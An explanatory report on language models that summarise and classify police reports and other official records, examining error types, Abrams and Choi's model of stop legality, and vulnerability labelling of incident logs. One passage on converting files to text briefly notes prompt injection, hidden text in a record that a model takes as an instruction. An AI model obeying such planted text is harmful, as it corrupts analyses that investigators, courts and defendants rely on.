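# Language models analysing police reports and other official records: reliability and manipulation

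## How a language model reads an official record, and where errors enter

Official records are documents that public bodies and regulated institutions create or file as part of their duties, such as police reports, court filings and companies' annual reports. Most are largely prose, and they accumulate faster than people can read them. Police forces, courts and researchers have therefore begun to use large language models for part of the reading. These are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, one word or word fragment at a time. Given a record and an instruction, a model can summarise the record, extract facts from it or sort it into a category.

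A language model's analysis of an official record can go wrong in two separate ways. The model can misstate or misclassify the record's content (a reading error), or the record itself can misstate or omit what happened, by mistake or on purpose (a record error). A better model makes fewer reading errors, but it may still repeat a record error exactly.

### Who uses models on official records

Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales*, counted 58 AI tools. A third were in regular use and another 38% had reached the trial stage. Most are used early in a case, with 43 serving investigations, two the charging decision and one the trial in court. The count includes face recognition and crime prediction, so the number of language models is smaller. The team also found in interviews that interest in language models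 was strong and growing, and that document summarisation was being trialled. Hardly anyone had evaluated these tools, partly because there is no agreed standard for a good summary.

The British government wants police to adopt AI quickly. In June 2026 the Home Office announcement *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* set out pilots in up to ten forces of software that helps officers sort and summarise digital evidence. All forces are due to follow in 2027. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* lists a tool, on the same timetable, that prepares and quality-checks case files. A month later the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* promised legislation on disclosure, the process by which investigators review material and the defence learns what is relevant. Officers currently write a summary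 by hand for every file that could be relevant, and an average fraud case contains over four million documents.

American policing has no such central plan. The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* describes BriefAI, a product that summarises case information for investigators and supervisors. Its vendor, Mark43, has more than 300 public safety agencies as customers. The company told reporters that dozens of them were using, testing or evaluating its AI features.

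The best figures for the courts come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 responded. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Much of this use was legal research. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) puts document review at 15.5% and summarising text or audio at 7.3%. Because only about 22% of the sample responded, these percentages could be too high or too low.

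Researchers, by contrast, want counts from the same records that would be too expensive to make by hand. Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2025), in *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, compared model labels with human ones on Boston police reports, and *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applies the approach to a British police force's incident logs. Abrams and Choi, in *Prose and Cons*, used a model to judge the legality of about a million police stops. They expect the method to be useful to lawyers who sue police departments too, because it reduces the cost of litigation. Defence lawyers and journalists also have too many records to read by hand, and they usually have only what an agency gives them.

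### One stop, from the street to a decision

Take an invented case. On a winter evening in an American city, an officer sees a man beside a parked car, stops him, pats him down for weapons, finds nothing and lets him go. The man was waiting for a friend and had touched no car. The officer's narrative, the free-text part of the record, reads:

> Police observed male in dark jacket pulling on door handles of parked vehicles. Male stopped for investigation. Frisked for officer safety, neg results. Male released.

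The door handles matter because police in the United States need reasonable articulable suspicion to stop someone, which means the officer must be able to state specific facts that suggest involvement in a crime. Pulling on a row of door handles would very likely meet that standard, while standing beside a car would not.

Only the officer controls what goes into the first version. It was dark, and he may honestly believe he saw a hand on a handle, but the text would be identical if he had added the handles afterwards because the stop looked bad without them.

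A supervisor then approves the report. In the department that Abrams and Choi studied, officers type the narrative into a laptop in the car, and a sergeant checks it for completeness and for compliance with the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches and seizures. A sergeant who was not on the street can spot a missing reason much more easily than a false one. Even simple proofreading is unreliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes experiments at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced officers correcting prewritten reports missed many errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife.

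The agency then stores the record and controls who sees it. Police data usually combine narratives with structured fields such as date, time and type of crime, according to a review by Lukmanjaya et al. (2026). If our officer forgot to tick the box for a frisk, anyone who counts frisks from the boxes will miss this one, even though the narrative mentions it. The agency may also redact the record or refuse to release it. Selective disclosure can mislead even when every released page is true. For example, a reporter who receives only records of stops that ended in arrest will not learn about the man by the car.

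Software must convert the file to plain text before a model can process it, and whoever runs that software (often a vendor) controls this step. Scanning can garble words or drop a page. Police prose is also awkward and full of shorthand like "neg results"; *Improving Crash Data Quality with Large Language Models* (2025) describes wide variation in length, spelling and style among crash reports. A file can also contain text that a person would not notice on the page but that the model receives as an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. The text may already have passed through other programs, too. Calder, Oswald and colleagues call this tool chaining in *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) and warn that the combined effect of the errors is hard to measure, especially when the chain crosses from one organisation to another.

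The people who choose the model and write its instructions, the prompt, control the model step. Asking "Was this stop lawful?" calls for a verdict on an event, while asking "Does this narrative state facts that would justify a stop?" keeps the question to the text, which is all the model has. With either prompt, the model can misread the record. It might, for example, summarise a man pulling on door handles as a man breaking into cars.

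Finally, a person acts on the output, as when a commander picks officers for retraining or a prosecutor decides on a charge. The danger is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A British case illustrates this danger. In 2025 the authorities banned Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a football match, partly because of police intelligence that later proved inaccurate. Calder and colleagues recount that the chief constable of West Midlands Police afterwards told Parliament that an erroneous result about an earlier match had come from Microsoft's Copilot, not from a Google search as he had previously understood.

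A trial might catch some of these errors, but many cases never go to trial. Calder and colleagues cite official figures for England and Wales in which 73% of cases in magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court end in a guilty plea. After a guilty plea, a case summary with an invented detail can go straight to the sentencing judge.

### A faithful reading of a false report

Suppose the model is given the invented narrative and asked whether it states facts that would justify the stop. The model correctly answers yes, and a lawyer with the same four sentences would probably agree. But the answer is useless as a finding about what happened that evening, because it relies on a record error, the false statement that someone touched the handles.

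Researchers typically score a model against expert labels, meaning trained people's judgments of the same records. If the experts see only the text, their labels inherit its errors, and a model that agrees with them is scored as correct. Suppose a police report makes an unlawful stop appear lawful. A model that misread the report and flagged the stop as unlawful would be marked wrong, even though it was right about the stop. A high score is therefore evidence that the model rarely misreads records, but it is very little evidence that the records are accurate.

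When a model's answer conflicts with an official database, the conflict alone doesn't show which is wrong. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) sensibly reports how often models' coding of police crash narratives agrees with the official fields and doesn't call either correct where they differ. Sometimes the narrative does show that a field is wrong. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) notes that crash narratives reveal under-reporting in the coded fields of the same police records, much as our narrative reveals the unticked frisk. Comparing the narrative with the fields can catch such slips, but it can't test the officer's account of the door handles, because he wrote nothing that contradicts it. Checking that account requires evidence he doesn't control, such as footage from a shop across the road.

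The officer also has reasons to prefer his own version. The Federation of American Scientists points out that prosecutors use police reports when they decide on charges, officers refresh their memory from them before testifying, and investigators study them when someone accuses an officer of misconduct. The legal standard adds to the pressure because the officer must be able to articulate his reasons, and he does so in the narrative. Lawyers and companies have similar motives, since a lawyer files a brief to win and a company wants its annual report to reassure investors.

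Officers' incentive to lie in their reports will vary. In the city that Abrams and Choi studied, officers who reported stops without adequate grounds long faced no consequences, and more recently most have received only a verbal warning. Abrams and Choi take this as a reason to think that officers had little incentive to lie. That seems reasonable for the period they cover, when lawyers reviewed about 4% of stops. The argument would be weaker for a department that ran a model over every narrative and acted on the results, because the right phrase would then help the officer every time.

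### What the model does with the text

A language model receives the prompt and the record as one long string of word fragments, called tokens. It then computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write a summary, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the string and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so summarising the same report twice can produce different results.

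Sorting records into categories uses the same mechanism. Abrams and Choi ask their model whether a stop had legal grounds, instruct it to answer "Yes" or "No", and compare the probabilities of the two words. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.72 and "No" 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. The score is then 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. A score near 1 or 0 is a confident answer, while one near 0.5 is close to a guess. Stops with a score of 0.80 may not actually have legal grounds 80% of the time. This has to be tested, and models differ considerably in how well their scores match the actual rates.

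This procedure never compares the finished summary with the record. The record strongly influences which tokens are likely, but so do patterns the model learned in training. If reports of frisks often mention a bulge at the waistband, the model may mention one too, whether or not this officer saw it. An addition that the record doesn't support is usually called a hallucination. Calder and colleagues give an example from a trial at Hertfordshire Constabulary, where a tool turned witness interviews into written statements. One statement described a woman as of average height with brown hair, although nobody in the interview had described her.

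Omissions are harder to spot, because a summary with a gap still reads smoothly. Calder and colleagues point out that the safeguards in commercial models may strip out swearing, and the exact words someone shouted are sometimes the evidence.

### Counting a model's errors

Suppose lawyers label 1,000 stop narratives as lawful or unlawful, and a model independently flags those it classifies as unlawful. The counts below are invented.

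| | Lawyers: unlawful | Lawyers: lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: unlawful | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Model: lawful | 50 | 750 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all records on which the model agrees with the lawyers. Here they agree on 150 unlawful stops and 750 lawful ones out of 1,000 records, so accuracy is 90%. The 50 lawful stops that the model flagged are false positives. The 50 unlawful stops that it didn't flag are false negatives, so the model missed a quarter of all the unlawful stops despite its 90% accuracy.

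The base rate is how common the thing being looked for is, here 20%. Without it, an accuracy figure means little. A program that answered "lawful" every time would score 80% on this table. The real numbers are close to that. Lawyers judged 80.3% of the stops in Abrams and Choi's sample lawful, so the 90.1% accuracy of the study's best model has to be compared with 80.3%.

How far a flag can be trusted also depends on the base rate of unlawful stops. In the table, 150 of the 200 flagged stops, or three in four, are unlawful. If the same model were used in a city where only 20 stops in 1,000 are unlawful, and it still caught three quarters of those and wrongly flagged one lawful stop in 16, it would find 15 unlawful stops and raise about 61 false alarms. Its accuracy would rise to about 93%, but four out of five flags would be wrong, and using the number of flags to estimate the rate of unlawful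 stops would give nearly four times the true rate. A defence lawyer looking for unlawful stops could still use these flags if she read each flagged narrative herself, but a department that disciplined officers on the flags alone would mostly be punishing people for lawful stops.

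## Judging the legality of a million police stops from officers' reports

After a lawsuit over its stops and frisks, the city that Abrams and Choi studied accepted a monitoring agreement under which the plaintiffs' attorneys read a random sample of stops and decide whether each narrative gives adequate grounds. The attorneys had labelled 41,332 of the 1,010,099 stops that officers recorded between 2012 and 2023. Abrams and Choi trained language models to imitate the attorneys, then ran the best one on all the stops. The paper doesn't name the city, but the instructions in its appendix mention the "PPD consent decree", which suggests the city is Philadelphia.

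Abrams and Choi know of only one earlier attempt, *Computationally Assessing Suspicion* (Oliver, Gray and colleagues, 2024), which used court opinions about highway stops in which police hold a driver until a drug-sniffing dog arrives. They object that few stops reach a judge, and that judges probably frame the facts to support their rulings. Officers' narratives cover far more ordinary stops, and someone other than the officer judges whether the stop was legal. But officers also choose which facts to write down, and they do so after the decision those facts have to justify.

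### What the attorneys looked for

An officer needs reasonable articulable suspicion to stop someone, a standard that comes from the Supreme Court case *Terry v. Ohio*. To frisk the person, the officer also needs facts suggesting that they are armed and dangerous.

Abrams and Choi explain this in instructions they first wrote for law students and later gave to a model. The facts must concern the particular person, come from a reasonably reliable source and suggest a crime. An officer's own observation normally counts as reliable. An anonymous tip is never enough without corroboration, and loitering, nervousness and presence in a high-crime area are never enough on their own.

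In one real narrative, police stopped a male they saw "acting suspiciously" in front of a high school, and the attorneys found no grounds for the stop. They accepted the stop of a man who had stood with a group in the doorway of a Chinese food store and blocked customers. They also accepted the stop of a man who matched a detailed description of someone reportedly breaking into a building. He turned out to be a subcontractor working there, but the legality of a stop depends on what the officer knew beforehand.

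For the same reason, finding a gun can't justify a stop that had no grounds, and the attorneys ignored outcomes when labelling. However, in the 2025 version of the paper, Abrams and Choi print a prompt for one of their models that counts stops as justified if the suspect had contraband, such as weapons or drugs. Training on the attorneys' labels probably outweighs a line in a prompt, but a model that followed it would judge stops partly by what the officer found afterwards.

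Only one attorney on the plaintiffs' side reviewed each stop, and Abrams and Choi left out stops without a clear label. For the 80.3% of stops counted as lawful, "lawful" means only that an attorney thought the narrative stated adequate grounds.

### Training a model to imitate them

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model on labelled examples of one task. Abrams and Choi used 80% of the labelled stops for training (about 33,000), 10% for comparing settings, and the last 10% for the final test. The training data included none of the test stops, so memorising narratives couldn't raise the models' scores.

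In training, the model reads a narrative and gives a probability p that the stop was lawful. The software then computes a penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, and adjusts the model to reduce its average over N stops:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

Here y is 1 if the attorney labelled the stop lawful and 0 if not. For a stop the attorney called lawful, the penalty is about 0.11 if the model gave "lawful" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gave 0.1. Because confident mistakes bring such large penalties, a model that often errs on some type of narrative learns to be less sure about it. Abrams and Choi used this loss for Llama, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They expect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which they used for GPT-4.1, does something similar, but OpenAI doesn't publish the details.

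For Llama, they also used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to them. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters has a million entries. If the correction is the product of a 1,000 by 8 table and an 8 by 1,000 table, training has to set only 16,000 numbers. The resulting model runs on a single graphics processor, which a police department or law office could afford more easily than a very large model.

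After training, each stop gets a score P between 0 and 1, computed from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Its confidence is the distance from the midpoint:

c = |P − 0.5|

A stop with a score of 0.80 has a confidence of 0.30, and one with a score of 0.03 has a confidence of 0.47. Ranking the test stops by confidence shows whether the model is right more often when it is more confident.

### How good is 90%?

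The results below are for stops. The word-count models are older statistical methods that see only which words a narrative contains and how often.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy on its most confident half | Share of stops it can sort at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 90.1% | 98.7% | 85.0% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 87.9% | 98.2% | 74.6% |
| Random forest (word counts) | 83.6% | 94.3% | 43.0% |
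| Logistic regression (word counts) | 83.4% | 95.1% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.2, not fine-tuned | 81.5% | 92.5% | 17.0% |
| "Lawful" every time | 80.3% | – | – |
| Law student | 77.0% | 93.5% | 41.9% |

The baseline is again answering "lawful" every time, which is 80.3% accurate. Abrams and Choi also give 80.3% as the accuracy of the police, on the assumption that officers thought every stop they made was lawful. So the claim that the model far exceeds police officers means only that it beats this baseline. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 cuts the baseline's error rate in half, from 19.7% to 9.9%. Untuned GPT-5.2 makes only about 6% fewer errors than the baseline, and a simple word count does better than GPT-5.2.

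The law student scored below the constant answer, but he could tell lawful stops from unlawful ones fairly well. The area under the ROC curve measures this as the chance that a method ranks a random lawful stop above a random unlawful one. It is 50% for the constant answer, 75.9% for the student, 77.6% for untuned GPT-5.2 and 93.7% for fine-tuned GPT-4.1. The student used a different threshold from the attorneys for calling a stop lawful. He also had feedback on only dozens of cases, while the fine-tuned models learned from tens of thousands. Because he was just one person, his score is weak evidence of how law students in general would do.

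The 81.5% printed for GPT-5.2 may well belong to o3, an older OpenAI model. Abrams and Choi tested o3 in the 2025 version of the paper, and all of its published figures match those now printed for GPT-5.2 to the last digit, which would almost never happen with two different models. The 81.5% therefore shouldn't be taken as a limit on what newer models can do without fine-tuning. The rows for Llama, the word-count models and the student haven't changed either, although the share of stops set aside for testing fell from 30% to 10%. The GPT-4.1 result is new, but its lead over the other rows may come from comparing scores on different sets of stops.

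The published F1 score of 0.939 allows a rough estimate of how GPT-4.1's errors divide between missed unlawful stops and false alarms. The score equals 2A / (2A + errors), where A is the number of lawful stops that the model correctly judges lawful. Per 1,000 stops there are 99 errors, so A is about 762. If 803 of the 1,000 stops are lawful, as in the full labelled sample, the model wrongly flags about 41 of them as unlawful. The other 58 errors are cases where it judges one of the 197 unlawful stops lawful. Rounding in the published figures could shift these counts by ten or so. On this estimate, GPT-4.1 misses about three in ten unlawful stops, and nearly a quarter of its flags are wrong.

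The headline that the model is 95% accurate on 85% of stops sounds better than 90.1%, but it describes the same errors. The accuracy on the remaining 15% has to be

(0.901 − 0.85 × 0.95) / 0.15 ≈ 0.62

which isn't far above a coin toss. More than half of all the errors fall in this small group. That is still useful, because a department could send the uncertain narratives to lawyers. Of the million stops, though, 15% is about 150,000 narratives, more than three times as many as the attorneys labelled in the whole study. The other 85% would still contain about 43,000 errors that nobody looked at. With no human review at all, an error rate of 9.9% over 1,010,099 stops comes to about 100,000 stops.

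Frisks are harder to judge: GPT-4.1 is right 80.8% of the time, while labelling every frisk "lawful" would be right 73.6% of the time. The model can classify only 43.5% of frisks at 95% accuracy. It has to find grounds for thinking the person was armed, and it had far fewer examples to learn from, because the attorneys' labels cover only 7,795 frisks.

### When the lawyers disagree

All these figures are measured against the plaintiffs' attorneys' labels, which are assumed to be correct. In 2023 the city's attorney labelled 1,311 of the same stops, and the two sides agreed on 1,140 of them, or 87.0%. The model agrees with the plaintiffs' attorneys more often than the city's attorney does.

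Abrams and Choi suggest that the model may therefore be close to the best achievable score. This is plausible, though that score is higher than the lawyers' 87.0% agreement rate. Suppose every stop has a right answer, and each lawyer independently finds it 93% of the time. Both would be right on 86.5% of stops and both wrong on 0.5%, so they would agree on 87.0%. A perfect model would score 93% against either lawyer's labels, because the other 7% of those labels would be wrong.

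However, the lawyers probably don't err independently. They represent opposite sides of a lawsuit, and each side has reasons to read a report with little detail in its own favour. A model that learns the plaintiffs' habits can score well on the plaintiffs' labels without being any closer to what a court would decide. There are enough disagreements to affect the overall result. If all 171 were stops that only the plaintiffs' side called unlawful, the city's attorney would have put the rate of unlawful stops 13 percentage points lower, though the true difference is probably smaller. No two plaintiffs' attorneys labelled the same stop, so there is no way to tell how much of the disagreement comes from vague law and how much from taking sides.

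One result suggests that vagueness accounts for much of the disagreement. Abrams and Choi sorted the 1,311 stops into eight groups by the model's confidence. The two sides agreed on 65.4% of stops in the least confident group and 95.6% in the most confident. The model's confidence is low on roughly the same narratives that divide the lawyers, so a competent lawyer would defend some of the answers counted as errors there.

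### Race and individual officers

For the full million stops, Abrams and Choi keep the model's score instead of turning it into a yes or no. If the scores match the true rates, 100 stops with a score of 0.80 add 80 lawful and 20 unlawful stops to the total, whereas yes-or-no answers would count all 100 as lawful. They then run a regression:

score = officer's own level + β₁ · Black + β₂ · female + β₃ · Hispanic + controls + error

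The analysis compares stops by the same officer and controls for area, squad, hour and year. Stops of Black suspects are 1.0 percentage point more likely to be unlawful than stops of White suspects. The gap is 0.8 points between men and women and 0.3 points between Hispanic and other suspects. It is largest, at 1.6 points, between non-Hispanic Black men and non-Hispanic White men.

These differences are small next to an overall rate of 19.7%. But 70% of the people in the labelled sample were Black, and at that share one percentage point is roughly 7,000 more unlawful stops over the period. The comparison also covers only people who were stopped. It can't show whether officers stop Black people for minor offences they ignore in White people, since each of those stops would be lawful.

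A one-point difference is small enough that errors in the model's scores could have caused it. If GPT-4.1 gave stops of Black suspects scores that were slightly too low, a gap would appear even if the attorneys had seen none. Abrams and Choi test for this with labelled stops that the model hadn't trained on. They subtract the model's score from the attorney's label and check whether the error varies with the suspect's race, ethnicity or sex. The differences in error between groups were small and not statistically significant, which they take as support for using the scores without correction.

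The test is the right one but probably too weak. A test set of about 4,100 stops would include some 2,900 Black and 1,150 White suspects. Given the size of the model's errors, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be nearly two percentage points either way, so a bias as large as the reported gap could easily go unnoticed. The gap's p-value (under 0.001) doesn't rule this out, because it is calculated as if the million model scores were measurements. Comparing the attorneys' own labels for Black and White suspects would be a useful check, because it doesn't involve the model and the 41,332 labels give a margin of error of just under one point.

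Officers may also describe people differently depending on their race. Abrams and Choi argue that this would make the true gap larger than their estimate, because a biased officer would describe a Black man in more incriminating terms, making the stop look better justified. But officers might also take less care over reports on Black men because they expect fewer complaints. More of those reports would then fail the standard, and the estimate would exaggerate the difference in the stops themselves. I would not call the estimate a lower bound without checking it against footage.

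The wording problem is worse for studies that adjust for the narrative. In *Are Police Biased?*, Choi (2024) added the text of more than a million stops to regressions on stop outcomes, which normally adjust only for coded fields. According to the paper's abstract, the text explains considerably more of the variation and substantially changes the conclusions about race, ethnicity and gender. But if an officer writes "loiter" about Black people and "linger" about White people who do the same thing, adjusting for the wording removes part of the racial difference that the study set out to measure. Abrams and Choi give this example in their 2025 version to explain why they had left race out. They add that an officer knows what he found before he writes the report, so he may mention a bulge only when there was a gun.

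Judging the narrative itself avoids part of this difficulty, because the attorneys assess whether the words meet the standard, regardless of why the officer chose them. But the difficulty remains if readers treat the result as a finding about what happened on the street, which the current version's estimates of racial disparities encourage.

The same regression estimates each officer's rate of unlawful stops. An officer with a dozen recorded stops can look very bad or very good by luck, so Abrams and Choi pull each estimate towards the average, most strongly for officers with the least data. After this adjustment, the officers at the 10th and 90th percentiles are 14.4 percentage points apart. Abrams and Choi call this difference modest, and it is modest for city-wide policy. In their simulation, replacing the worst tenth of officers with median ones lowers the rate of unlawful stops by 1.1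 percentage points, and replacing the entire worse half lowers it by 2.5, so most unlawful stops evidently don't come from a few bad officers. For the person being stopped, the difference is larger than "modest" suggests, because about 27% of one officer's stops are unlawful, compared with 13% of the other's.

Some of that spread may come from differences in how officers write their reports. An officer who makes lawful stops but writes only "male stopped for investigation" will look worse than a colleague who explains his reasons. If the officers with the most unlawful stops also exaggerate the most, they would look closer to average than they are, which would narrow the spread.

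### Did the officers tell the truth?

Besides the lack of consequences for unlawful stops, Abrams and Choi give three reasons to trust the narratives. About a fifth of the narratives fail the standard, which suggests that many officers didn't worry about meeting it. The narratives are also short statements of fact, which officers could hardly exaggerate without lying outright. The department also audits narratives against body-camera footage, which was available for most of the period.

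The high failure rate is good evidence that the officers who wrote the failing narratives were candid. It is much weaker evidence that the officers who wrote the other 80% were, because those narratives would include any successful lies. A lie could be as simple as a few extra words. "Acting suspiciously in front of a high school" fails, but it would probably pass with "and looking into parked cars" added. An officer who half remembers the man glancing at a car might add those words without quite lying.

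Officers had a stronger incentive to make some stops look lawful than others. They found contraband in 7.7% of the labelled stops, and a court can exclude evidence from an unlawful stop. An officer who has just found a gun therefore has a good reason to make the stop look lawful, even if his department would never punish him for an unlawful one.

Abrams and Choi note that the share of lawful stops rose substantially as the department introduced body cameras. If officers had been inventing grounds and the cameras had deterred them, the share should have fallen. The rise counts against widespread lying of a kind that cameras prevent, but it isn't conclusive, because officers who expect a review may also write fuller reports, and the lawyers were monitoring the department as well. A camera may also miss the crucial moment. If an officer says he watched from across the street as a man tried door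 handles, the footage may begin only when the officer walks up to him.

Abrams and Choi also respond to the concern that an officer may just be a poor writer. *Terry* requires officers to be able to articulate their reasons, so they argue that failing to do so is itself a legal defect, and that an audit should flag a narrative without grounds. This is a good answer when an officer had grounds and left them out, although one who wrote too little on a laptop might still explain himself adequately in court. But it doesn't address the officer who wrote down grounds he didn't have. His narrative would contain everything the law requires him to articulate, and the untuned model is instructed not to doubt it: "Do not invent facts or discount ones that are written, even if implausible."

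### Once the verdict has consequences

If a department disciplined officers based on the model's verdicts, officers would have a reason to bring the failure rate down, and the argument from weak incentives would no longer hold. Police have altered other data when superiors used it to judge them. The cameras would still restrain officers, but only to the extent that someone compares the footage with the reports.

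Officers could write reports that pass the model's review without understanding how it works. In their 2025 version, Abrams and Choi used o3 to identify the main reason for each stop. The attorneys had rejected 77% of the stops whose main reason was loitering and 54% of those for suspicious conduct. An officer who got such narratives back with a warning would soon learn to give a different reason. Some officers would make fewer bad stops, as intended, but others would only change what they write.

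A department that saw only the scores couldn't tell these responses apart. Suppose that in 50 of every 1,000 stops, officers begin adding a false detail that makes an unlawful stop look lawful. The measured rate of unlawful stops would drop from 19.7% to 14.7%, although officers were making the same stops as before. Experts labelling the new reports would rely on the same false details, so the model might even keep its 90% accuracy. Officers who still wrote honest but inadequate narratives would receive most of the punishment.

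Abrams and Choi also suggest that a fine-tuned model could advise officers before they stop or frisk someone. An officer would describe what he sees, and the model would estimate whether that is enough to justify the stop or frisk. This could keep an honest officer who is unsure of the law from making an unlawful stop. But a dishonest officer could learn from the same answer that his account needs another fact, and try different facts until the score goes up. If the department audits reports with the same model, he would know in advance that his will pass.

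The 2025 version warns that officers could use the feedback to "manipulate their descriptions of stops" and hide unconstitutional behaviour. It proposes basing the advice on body-camera recordings, which are harder to manipulate. Axon's Draft One already drafts reports from body-camera audio. The current version still proposes live advice but calls it speculative and mentions only "behavioral hurdles".

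The 2025 version also claims that none of these problems apply to audits, which it calls a safe place to start. That holds for a study of old records, because the officers who wrote them didn't know a model would read them. The claim is much less convincing for a continuing audit with penalties, which gives officers the same feedback as live advice, but more slowly.

An officer can also avoid a bad score by not recording the stop. Abrams and Choi write that for audits they observe "the full universe of relevant outcomes", but they see only the stops that officers entered in the database. *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2026) studied unrecorded stops through body-camera footage from New York. A federal court found in 2013 that the police department's stop-and-frisk practices there were unconstitutional. An article in Vital City explains that New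 York officers must document an encounter as a stop once the person isn't free to leave, and that unreported and mislabelled stops undermine checks on whether police follow the Constitution.

According to the University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities*, models could recognise stops from the recordings with over 80% accuracy, and underdocumented stops with over 70% accuracy from the language alone. With the models' help, reviewers could watch a quarter of the footage and find more than half of the undocumented stops that manual audits had identified. A random quarter would be expected to contain about a quarter of them.

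## Extracting facts from incident logs and misconduct files

People often want simple facts from official records, such as whether a report mentions that someone was homeless, when an incident happened or which officer a complaint names. Finding these facts doesn't take the legal training needed to judge a police stop, and language models answer many of these questions correctly. But researchers who use the models on large collections run into two problems: the models report things that aren't in the text, and police agencies decide which texts researchers can search.

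### Signs of vulnerability in Boston reports

Nobody knows what share of police work involves people who are mentally ill, addicted or homeless. Relins and colleagues cite a North American review in which the share of calls involving mental disorder ranged from 1% when dispatchers coded the calls to 9% when researchers observed in the field. Many such figures depend on busy staff remembering to tick a box.

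The team instead used narratives from Boston's police department, which publishes short reports on people whom officers stop or observe. Of these, 32,218 were long enough to use, with a median length of 81 words. A model labelled each report "positive", "inconclusive" or "negative" separately for evidence of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. Some reports are easy to label, such as one in which a woman told officers that she had a drinking problem and was homeless. Others are harder. A man walking back and forth on Dorchester Avenue said that he hoped to meet a girl and possibly have drinks, and also that he was in AA (Alcoholics Anonymous). The team's definitions count AA as evidence of dependence only if the person is clearly still drinking.

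The team tested two sizes of Llama and OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, all now old models, and ran each one ten times on every report it tested. For comparison, two people with no background in the subject labelled 500 reports using written definitions, and the researchers settled their disagreements. The two labellers disagreed about substance misuse in 23.6% of reports and about each of the other indicators in about 10%. These aren't expert labels, and some of the models' "errors" on substance misuse are cases where two careful readers would also disagree.

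The models usually flagged over 80%, and often over 90%, of the reports in which the human coders saw some evidence. They erred mainly by flagging reports in which the coders saw none. For substance misuse alone, GPT-4o answered "inconclusive" on 48 reports that the coders called negative. The researchers read the smallest model's mistakes on drugs and found that it often treated nervous or erratic behaviour as a sign of drug use. It also sometimes cited drinking, although its prompt excluded alcohol as evidence.

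A person's described race and sex made little difference to the models' answers. GPT-4o rewrote 100 reports in 15 versions each that differed only in those descriptions, and the largest shift in any model's answers was 5.4 percentage points. This is reassuring about the models, but the test did not examine whether officers choose different words depending on a person's race or sex.

### A British force's logs

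In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks tried a similar method on 2,977 incident logs from one British force. Control-room staff and officers type these logs in their own shorthand during the incident, and several people may add to the same log.

The need for secrecy shaped the study's design. Before handing over the logs, the force deleted every word that wasn't on an approved list, removing 6.9% of 1.18 million words. The list favoured common words, so the name of a hostel or an unusual medicine could easily have been deleted. The remaining text had to stay on a secure university system with a single graphics card, which ruled out a model like GPT-4o. Relins and Birks therefore had GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, label 10,000 Boston examples, and they fine-tuned a small, 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate its answers. They then used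 the Llama model, trained on American reports, to analyse British logs with words missing.

The model first had to quote up to two passages that might point to a factor such as mental ill health. Only if it found any did it grade the evidence as weak, moderate or strong. It didn't distinguish consistently between "weak" and "moderate" across runs, so the researchers reduced the labels to "no evidence", "uncertain" and "strong evidence". A single reviewer then checked 250 stretches of text, and the researchers used the errors the reviewer found to correct the totals.

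| Signs of | Logs the model flagged | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4–26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7–6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3–10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1–4.0% |

The model flagged homelessness in more than three times as many logs as the corrected estimate. It counted people as homeless because they were in a hotel, in hospital or missing. The reviewer judged each text with the model's label in view, which tends to encourage agreement, so a reviewer who couldn't see the labels might have found more errors. Relins and Birks doubt that a second reviewer would have changed the results much, since any competent reader would catch errors such as counting hotel guests as homeless.

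The 22.9% covers only what staff wrote down, so the share of incidents that involved someone mentally ill could well be higher.

The force's own flags did not help decide who was right. Control-room staff had flagged 358 logs as involving mental ill health, but the model found no evidence of it in 121 of these. It found strong evidence in another 220 logs that had no flag. The researchers read some of the texts and found that many flagged logs were about prank calls, dropped calls or traffic incidents, while unflagged ones contained the name of a mental illness or a description of self-harm. A flag may reflect information from another system, such as a record of an earlier visit to the same address, or someone under pressure may just have ticked a box.

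### Running the model again

Randomness in a model's output affects labels as well as summaries. Suppose the model answers "evidence" on a borderline log with probability 0.7. A single run will give the other answer 30% of the time, and a majority vote over five runs will do so about 16% of the time. All five runs will agree only about 17% of the time, so the researcher can usually tell from the disagreement that the log is borderline.

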